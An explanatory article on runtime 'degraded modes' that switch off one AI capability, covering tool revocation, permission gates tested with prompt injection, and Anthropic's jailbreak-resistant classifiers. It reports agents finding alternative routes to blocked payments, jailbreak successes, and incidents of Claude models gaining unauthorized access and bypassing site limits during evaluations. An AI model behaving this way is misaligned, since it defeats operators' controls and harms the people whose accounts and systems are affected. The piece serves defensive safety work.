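# Can one capability of an AI model be switched off at runtime as a fail-safe?

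## What does it mean to switch off one capability as a fail-safe?

One general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, repair software and answer questions about virology, and a few of its abilities could help someone do serious harm. If the model's operator (the company that runs it) finds that one ability is dangerous, it can take the whole model out of service, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026, but this also stops every harmless use. A narrower remedy would switch off only the dangerous ability while the model keeps running, and switch it on again once the danger has passed.

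A capability here is the ability to perform a particular kind of task, not the willingness to do so. The target capability is the one the operator wants to switch off. A degraded mode is a state in which the target capability is off, the others still work, and the operator can restore full service. A fail-safe is a design in which a fault leaves the system in its safe state. In a lift, for example, electric current holds the brakes open, so they clamp shut if the power fails. A degraded mode that an engineer can select by hand is therefore a fail-safe only if the system also enters that mode when the switching mechanism breaks.

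### Three meanings of "off"

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin: a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The word "tried" is figurative for a program, but it helps distinguish refusal from inability. A model that declines questions about nerve agents still has the capability if it answers them correctly once someone gets past the refusal. It is hard to establish whether a model has a capability because researchers can only infer it from behaviour in particular contexts, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out. The tools available to a system also affect what it can do.

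"Off" can describe three states. The model may lack the knowledge, because its training never covered the subject or because later training erased it. It may have the knowledge but not express it, because the model declines or a filter blocks the answer before it reaches the user. Or it may express the knowledge freely but be unable to act on it, like a model that can explain how to break into a server but has no network connection. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar distinction in the European Union's code of practice for AI, which treats a model's propensities (its tendencies) and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings let it do) as sources of risk beyond its capabilities. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model itself lacks the capability only in the first state. But a filter or a disconnected network may still be enough for an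 operator who needs to stop the danger within hours.

### Weights, activations and who holds them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The program first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention block mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on every vector separately: it multiplies the vector x by one matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their result to the vector instead of replacing it,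 so the MLP step is

x ← x + W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices and f is the function that flattens the negative numbers. After the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token, one token comes out, and the process starts again.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. They differ with every input and disappear afterwards, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. A change to the activations therefore lasts only as long as an engineer keeps applying it, while a change to the weights is included in every copy of the changed file. Because each block adds to a running total, an engineer can also add a vector to that total or skip part of a block, and the rest of the model will still run, though its output may be worse.

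A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This stage takes most of the computing power. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions but refuse some of them, and others can use it to undo those refusals.

Which switches are possible depends on who holds the model's weights. The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and users only send requests, whereas anyone can download released weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous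 version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had released and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone who has the weights can also easily remove an external filter. Even on a hosted model, a switch may keep a capability from users only for a limited time, because open models may soon catch up. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI safety institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

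### Failing towards refusal

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard source for the rule that a computer system should fail towards refusal. It lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. (Their term "capability" means an unforgeable electronic ticket that grants access to something, not an ability.) They argue that mistakes are more likely to be noticed if a system refuses everything except what its rules permit, because a faulty rule will usually turn away someone with a right to enter, who complains. If a system instead permits everything except what its rules forbid, a faulty rule lets the wrong person in, and in normal use nobody may notice.

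A mechanism fails closed if its own breakdown leaves the capability unavailable, and fails open if the breakdown makes the capability available. Most ways of switching off one AI capability follow the design that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. The model answers every request unless a detector assigns it to the forbidden subject, so a request that the detector misses goes through unnoticed. An operator could instead let the model answer only requests that a check has cleared, but a general-purpose model would soon lose its generality under that rule.

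Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that if an owner withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it, an immediate cut may do serious damage, but waiting until the user has finished may be unacceptable. The same problem arises with AI systems that work for hours on one job. Refusing access is also not always safe. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the old reading of the principle may no longer be enough for cars and planes, where a system that locks its user out can itself cause an accident. A hospital whose security team relies on a model to find intruders would face a similar problem if the model's cyber skills were switched off during an attack.

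### Five tests and four adversaries

Five tests bring out how good a switch is.

| Test | Question | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | How much of the target capability disappears in degraded mode? | Scores on a test of that capability, before and after |
| Leakage | How much of it remains available? | The same scores, plus requests in other wordings, other languages or small pieces |
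| Robustness to adversaries | Does the capability stay off when someone works to get it back? | Attempts, hours or training steps until an attack succeeds |
| Collateral loss | Which other capabilities suffer? | Scores on general tests, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Reversibility | Can the operator restore full service, and how fast? | Time to restore, and scores afterwards |

On any single test, the share of a capability that is removed and the share that leaks add up to the whole. They should still be listed separately, because a capability can leak in places the test does not cover. Removal is also in tension with reversibility. If an operator can restore a capability in a second, it must have been stored somewhere, and its safety depends on who else can access it there.

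Robustness has to be judged against a particular opponent. The mildest is an ordinary user who asks a question and gives up after a refusal. A determined jailbreaker keeps trying inputs designed to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Someone who can fine-tune the weights can instead train the capability back in. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only make this harder. They add that some hosted models are vulnerable to the same attack because their operators sell fine-tuning as a service.

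The remaining adversary is the model itself when it runs as an agent, planning and carrying out many steps with tools. Even without ill will, a model that has learned to finish its tasks may find another route to the blocked result, such as a second program that still has the missing function. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mechanism that prevents mistakes but that people can deliberately bypass has little value as protection. By that standard, a switch that stops only ordinary users prevents mistakes but offers little protection.

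### How researchers measure what is gone

Most of the measurements in this field come from two multiple-choice tests. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 questions, of which about 1,270 concern biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that the public test doesn't teach people how to cause harm. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, but kept 122 of the biology ones as a private set. Two models scored about the same on the private set as on the public biology questions, both before and after training meant to make them forget. WMDP is therefore a fair proxy for knowledge, but a much weaker measure of whether a model could guide a beginner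 through months of laboratory work.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and the team estimated expert accuracy at about 90%. Researchers use MMLU alongside WMDP to measure collateral loss. The WMDP score should fall while the MMLU score stays the same. Researchers still use the two together, for example in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a new way of making models forget. However, an average over 57 subjects can hide damage in subjects close to the removed knowledge. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from a model, its overall MMLU score barely moved, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped steeply.

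Both tests offer four answers per question, and the scorer takes whichever letter the model rates most probable, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%. A sensible measure of removal counts only the accuracy above that floor:

share removed = (original − degraded) / (original − 25)

A hypothetical model that scores 80% on WMDP normally and 35% in degraded mode has lost 45 of its 55 points above chance (25%), or 82%. Dividing by the full 80 would give 56% and make the switch look much weaker. The formula follows from assuming that a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Under that assumption, this model knows 73% of the answers normally and 13% in degraded mode, which is again an 82% drop. The measure becomes unreliable when the starting score is low. Zephyr-7B, a small model in the experiments of Li and colleagues, began at about 43% on the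 cyber questions, only 18 points above chance, so one point of accuracy changes the share removed by more than five percentage points.

A low score does not by itself show that knowledge is gone. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a prompt alone cut one model's arithmetic accuracy from 98% to 10%, without changing its weights. On a four-choice test, a score well below 25% is a sign that the knowledge remains, because a system has to identify the right answers to avoid them that reliably. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe, a very simple detector, to read the correct answers from their altered models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. This rules out knowledge that a simple detector could easily read, but not knowledge in a form that it cannot read or that a little fine-tuning would revive. Saltzer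 and Schroeder had already described the underlying problem. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require anticipating every threat.

### Capability control as a goal of its own

Developers have mostly treated blocking dangerous abilities as part of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a separate goal. Alignment depends on context, they write, because an answer that suits a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets hard limits that hold in every context. They also conjecture that blocking capabilities causes most of the performance loss from alignment training, though developers mix the two kinds of training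 so thoroughly that nobody has yet been able to separate their effects.

Siddiqui and colleagues divide the means of control by where they act. Data-based control shapes what the model learns from, for instance by filtering a subject out of the training text. It works only if the filter finds nearly all the relevant material, and if it misses some, the developer has to train the model again. Learning-based control changes the weights or the activations. It includes training a model to refuse, unlearning (further training meant to remove chosen knowledge) and activation steering (changing the activations while the model runs). System-based control surrounds the model with instructions, filters, monitors and limits on tools. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* instead divides safeguards into model, deployment and governance levels, and includes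 tests before release. Siddiqui and colleagues' division is more useful for a switch, because it follows what an operator would have to change to turn the capability off and on. For example, filtering the training data gives no switch unless the operator keeps a second model trained on the full data.

Siddiqui and colleagues also separate suppression, which hides a capability, from removal, which erases it. Steering and system-based control can only suppress. Training on examples of refusal also mostly suppresses. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability, but several studies have found traces from which the knowledge was recovered. Being able to recover a capability is a defect if the aim is permanent prohibition, their main concern, but it is partly what a temporary switch is meant to allow.

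Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no further control. They reply that attackers can always reframe the context, but this is not decisive, because a filter that blocks dangerous virology also has to judge what a request is about and could be misled in the same way. The second objection is that knowledge in a large model may be so spread out and interconnected that nobody can remove one hazardous part without damaging general reasoning, and that a model that keeps its general reasoning may be able to work out the missing part from harmless facts. Siddiqui and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that it is still worth making a capability harder to get at, even if an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights would succeed, because most realistic attackers have neither. That is a reasonable defence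 for a hosted model but a much weaker one for released weights, where one patient person can do the work once and share the result. They say firm guarantees are possible only at the system layer and only in some cases, mainly where ordinary code outside the model decides whether it may use a tool such as a bank's payment interface.

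## How much can be switched off by taking away tools?

A language model produces only text. It can send an email or move money only if its operator has connected it to software tools that do so, and the operator can cut that connection without changing the model's weights. Taking away tools is therefore the simplest way to switch off a model's capabilities to act on the world. How much this switches off depends on where the operator cuts the connection and what the remaining tools can do.

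### From text to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for £120. Around the model runs an ordinary program, often called a harness, which passes text in and out. The harness first puts a list of tools into the model's input, giving each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. The model processes this list together with the invoice and, instead of a sentence for the user, writes a structured request:

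`{"tool": "send_payment", "payee": "Hill Plumbing", "amount": 120}`

No money has moved yet. The harness recognizes the request by its format, checks that the tool exists and that the agent is allowed to use it, and runs the matching code. That code attaches a credential (a secret key or token issued by the bank) and sends the order over the network to the bank's server, which checks the credential, makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the model's input as text, and the model writes its next request or reports that it has finished.

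An operator who wants to stop payments can delete the payment tool from the list shown to the model, make the permission check refuse the tool, have the bank revoke the credential, or block network connections to the bank.

Deleting the tool from the list works only by influencing what the model requests. A model usually won't request a tool it has no description of, but an agent that has been running for hours may still have earlier payment requests in its input, and an email it opens could describe the tool. If the model then requests a payment and the harness runs every well-formed request, the payment goes through. The other three switches act after the model has written its request. The permission check compares the tool's name with a list, the bank compares a key with its records, and the firewall compares an address with its rules. None of these comparisons depends on the model's intentions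 or the text it has read.

An instruction to the model is weaker than any of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet. Closing that connection would have kept them off it. Anthropic had to search roughly 481 million transcripts to find out whether there had been other cases of unauthorized access.

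### An agent that loses payments

For example, an operator might want to switch off an agent's payments tool but keep its email, web browser and code execution tools. The table shows which ways of making a payment each switch blocks, assuming that the browser is logged in to the bank and that programs run by the agent can read the payment key.

| Route to a payment | Tool hidden from the model | Permission check refuses the tool | Payment key revoked | Bank's addresses blocked |
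|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request the payment tool anyway | May work | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Run a script that uses the same key | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Use the bank's website in the browser | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Buy from a shop that has a saved card | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Email a colleague and ask for the payment | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Revoking the key stops more than hiding the tool, which only removes the tool's description. The bank refuses a revoked key whichever program presents it, so revocation also stops the script, which bypasses the payment tool. It does not stop the browser, because the bank's website uses a different credential, the logged-in session. To remove the model's ability to pay, the operator has to find and revoke every credential that can authorize a payment, including cards that shops have stored. Even then, the model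 can email a colleague who has a valid credential and ask them to make the payment.

If the payment tool returns an error, the bank's website is an obvious next step for an agent trained to finish its tasks. The operator can close more routes by logging the browser out, keeping keys away from the code environment, limiting the network to a few approved addresses and requiring a person to approve any email that asks for money. Each measure makes the agent somewhat less useful for ordinary work. For instance, an agent that can reach only approved addresses is a poor research assistant. Switching off payments therefore reduces the agent's other abilities more through the restrictions on the browser, code environment and email than through the loss of the payment tool.

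Full service is easy to restore. The bank issues a new key, the harness lists the tool again, and the unchanged model works as before. Switching access off can take longer than restoring it because some services issue tokens that stay valid until they expire, perhaps an hour later. Cutting access in the middle of a job also raises the problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described for files. For example, the agent may already have ordered goods that it can no longer pay for.

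Unlike topics of conversation, tools are something an operator can list. This makes Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing anything not explicitly permitted practical for an agent with twenty tools. Under this rule, a new tool stays off until someone permits it.

### How well permission checks hold under attack

The underlying rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. It is another of the eight principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Tests of least privilege for AI agents mostly use prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent that follows them makes tool calls its user didn't want. These tests help in judging a switch because they show whether a check blocks the forbidden action when the model attempts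 it.

Without such a check, only the model's judgement prevents the action. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) gave four language models 100 ordinary requests each and tried five hidden attacks per request. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time when the agent decided one step at a time, and 79% when it first wrote a plan. More capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's.

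Other tests give lower figures. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites one in which 13 frontier models complied with between 0.5% and 8.5% of injection attacks, and another in which six frontier models complied with 13% to 43%. The first test involved 272,000 attacks, so even its lowest rate would mean more than 1,300 successes, too many for an operator to call a capability switched off.

Several research groups have tried to put the decision into software outside the agent. They usually test their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and a bank account. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Attack success is the share of pairs in which the attacker reaches that goal, and task success is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes.

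One simple defence is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's task and keeps only the tools that the task seems to need. It chooses them before the agent reads any hostile text, so the attacker cannot influence the choice. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed the results of this and other defences on 76 AgentDojo tasks, using published runs of GPT-4o, now an old model. With the filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks with the filter and 67.1% with no defence. A classifier that looked for injected instructions reduced attack success to 7.9%, but task success fell to 42.1%. Repeating the user's request to the agent raised task success to 82.9%, but 25.4% of attacks still succeeded.

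If the user's task requires a payment, a filter that works on whole tools has to leave the payment tool on, and an attacker can try to use it too. *Progent* (2025) therefore checks the details of each call as well as the tool's name. For example, a rule could allow payments only to the payee on the invoice. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

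The Progent paper also reports that the tool filter causes more tasks to fail than Progent does, because the filter has to block or allow each tool entirely. The recomputation on 76 tasks found no such loss, but that is too few tasks to be conclusive, as the margin of error for the filter's task success runs from 59% to 80%.

Someone still has to write the rules, though Progent can use a language model to do it. On a second benchmark, ASB, most failures of the rules the model wrote involved attack tools whose names and descriptions were very similar to those of harmless tools. Progent's developers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust, but an operator with a short, fixed list of tools does know this.

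*NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy, such as a company might already have, into a fixed gate that checks every tool call before it runs. Without the gate, attacks in the banking tests succeeded 46.5% of the time against an agent built on a Gemma model and 44.1% against one built on a Llama model. With the gate, the benchmark recorded no successful attack on the bank account. Across all four settings with the gate in place, a malicious call ran in one successful attack on the Gemma agent and two on the Llama agent, all in the travel tests. One attack worked against both agents because a compiled rule was weaker than the clause it was meant to enforce. The other worked only against the Llama agent, which emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. The written policy did not forbid this.

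These figures leave out some harm to the owners of the accounts and files, because AgentDojo counts only the attacker's exact goal. In the banking tests, payments ordered by injected instructions went to the account's existing payees instead of to the attacker. In nine of the workspace tests with Llama, the agent made deletions that an attacker had ordered.

Blocking all payments is easier than what these systems do, because they must let the right payments through. A gate that refuses every call to the payment tool doesn't need to distinguish between payees. However, a permitted tool may still cause a payment, which is the problem described in the table above.

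*Bounded Agents* offers a suitable way to test such a gate. It inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, in 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. The score therefore depends on the gate and not on how easily current models are fooled. Some inserted calls fail even without a defence because they need data that the agent has not yet collected. A tester therefore has to compare the attack success rate under the gate with the rate without a defence, not with 100%.

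### Gemini, Grok and Anthropic's evaluations

Companies have switched off single functions of deployed AI systems several times. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature, which used a separate model, Imagen 2. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for the inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

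Google paused only pictures of people, although it could have disconnected Imagen 2 entirely. Such a pause is more selective than removing a tool, and it requires something to judge what each picture would show. It lasted about six months because Google wanted to improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return in stages with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers and in English. Photorealistic pictures of identifiable people remained off, as did depictions of minors. Few users had a strong reason to get around the pause, so it is weak evidence of how well such a block holds up against determined people.

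Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had much more determined users. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found it producing thousands of sexualized images per hour without the consent of the people shown. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, which didn't change what the tool would do for them. Five days later, the company announced a block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to all users of xAI's social network X. The company's statement, quoted by DW, added that Grok on X would also refuse to generate such images from scratch for users in places where they are illegal.

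On the evening the block was announced, reporters using a free account in the Grok app could still make revealing images of a person, according to an article carried by techyes. The Washington Times (2026) also noted several reports that the restriction was not yet working. A test within hours of the announcement cannot show how well the block worked later. But the company's wording covered the Grok account and Grok inside X, and the reporters used the separate app. The image generator, like the agent's bank account, could be reached in more than one way.

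Anthropic made the broadest cut of the three companies, but only for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions and taken other unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension was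 to last until the company could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

One of the disclosed cases helps explain why Anthropic cut the whole connection. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The connection that lets an agent read a page also lets it fill in a form on that page. A network block can distinguish between addresses, but it cannot reliably allow reading while preventing actions, because some websites carry out an action when a program merely opens a link. Closing the connection prevents both, but evaluations can then no longer show how a model behaves on the live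 web, which a developer needs to know before releasing an agent that will work there.

### Knowledge needs no tool

Taking away a model's tools does not remove anything it can express in words. An agent that loses code execution can still write a program, and a patient user can copy and run it. The model does lose speed and independence, which matters a great deal when one agent could otherwise probe thousands of servers overnight.

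How much of a capability remains after taking away tools depends on the capability. Making payments is almost entirely action, so revoking the right credentials removes nearly all of it. Cyber attacks are partly action and partly knowledge. In biology, operators worry mostly about advice to a person in a laboratory, which a chatbot can give without tools. Removing a search tool stops a model from looking up facts it never learned, but leaves the facts already in its weights.

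The NOMOS results show the same limit. In the Slack tests with Llama, AgentDojo still counted 10.5% of attacks as successful with the gate in place, although no malicious tool call had run. AgentDojo sometimes counts calls that an agent only attempted, but it also includes attack goals that are met as soon as the agent writes certain words, which a gate on tool calls can't block. To block them, an operator needs a classifier that checks the text of requests and answers.

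## How do input and output classifiers block one subject?

A classifier here is a separate model or small detector that judges whether a request or an answer belongs to a blocked subject. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Path to Astra* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which combines trained refusals with classifiers around the model and a later search for misuse.

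### From written rules to a trained detector

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the content to allow and to block. Their example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. They found the list of allowed content essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

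To produce training examples, a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests in every category of the constitution and then answers them. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues add harmless requests collected from contractors, then fine-tune a language model on the whole labelled set. Larger classifiers and more training data both improved detection. To block a different subject, a developer writes a new constitution and repeats the process.

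### Thresholds and a million exchanges

The trained classifier scores each exchange between 0 and 1 to estimate how likely it is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals of ordinary requests within fixed limits. For one set of ordinary conversations, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point in the refusal rate.

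Dangerous requests are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless traffic produces many false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 300 of them harmful, and its operator is choosing between two thresholds. The error rates below are invented.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful exchanges caught | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless exchanges blocked | 0.05% | 1% |
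| Harmful exchanges caught | 270 | 297 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 30 | 3 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked (false alarms) | 500 | 9,997 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 35% | 3% |

The lower threshold stops 27 more harmful exchanges but also blocks about 9,500 more harmless ones, or roughly 350 for each additional harmful exchange stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm those 27 could cause. An operator might accept it to block advice on a biological weapon, but probably not to block advice on picking locks.

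*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberately low classifier threshold as a "safety margin". The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only harmless or borderline material. Anthropic used a larger margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

False alarms affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. A chemistry teacher may therefore find the service close to useless even when the overall refusal rate barely changes.

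### Stopping an answer halfway

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. An output classifier that scored only complete answers would delay every user, so the one built by Sharma and colleagues produces a new score after each token. They trained it to predict, from the beginning of an answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. When the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. Users keep whatever has already appeared, so the stop has to be immediate. During one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

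Classifiers leave the guarded model's weights unchanged. Settings in the operator's software control which classifiers run, at what thresholds and for which customers. The operator switches off a subject by turning on its classifier, and the change applies from the next exchange. Because the weights are unchanged, turning the classifier off restores the capability exactly as it was. The same model can also run in both states at once. For example, Anthropic offers one underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to selected organizations as Claude Mythos 5.

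A switch this fast requires a classifier that already exists. If the danger is new, the developer first has to write the constitution, generate the examples, train the classifier and set its threshold. An operator that wants a degraded mode for emergencies therefore has to guess in advance which subjects it may need to block.

### The first generation

In their main test, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The team estimates that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers, even when an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for a commercial service.

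A later version with a larger list of allowed content was more practical. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. It needed 23.7% more computing power.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the attacks from their main test. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them through, but the results still suggest that the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction.

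In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, no one got answers to all eight. Four participants then did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal.

### Reading the answer beside the question

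The first generation of classifiers checked requests and answers separately. An answer such as "heat it gently for twenty minutes, then let it cool" is harmless if the question was about custard but may be harmful if it was about a dangerous chemical. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this separation. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request as the model writes. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to check every answer.

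The next design was a cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the small classifier does not inconvenience the user, so that classifier's threshold can be very low. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed.

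In the final system, an even cheaper detector takes over the first stage. A linear probe uses the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations from all layers at one token, w is the list of the probe's learned weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of harm. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about eight billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

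Training a probe to work while the answer is still appearing is difficult because the training label covers only the exchange as a whole. A dangerous answer may open with the same harmless paragraph as an ordinary chemistry lesson, and simple training would push p towards one half on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word cannot raise the alarm. They also weight the training error at each token in proportion to e^z, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training then barely penalises the probe for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

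On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as the separate small classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes. Averaging their scores, a method known as an ensemble, caught more attacks than either one alone. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to deceive, because an attacker can more easily change what a model writes than what it computes internally. But a probe fits the activations of one particular model, so the developer has to train a new one for each release. (A probe's alarm can also trigger activation steering instead of a block.)

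The final system therefore works in two steps. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then blocks or allows each flagged exchange based on a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. It would refuse about 500 of every million exchanges.

| System | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Serious flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
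|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then ensemble | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run one of its larger models. With so little overhead, an operator could run detectors for several subjects at once.

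On equal terms, the final system refuses about a third less traffic than the first-generation design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design and found that it refused 0.073% of traffic, compared with 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it, and it includes any harmful requests that the system was right to flag.

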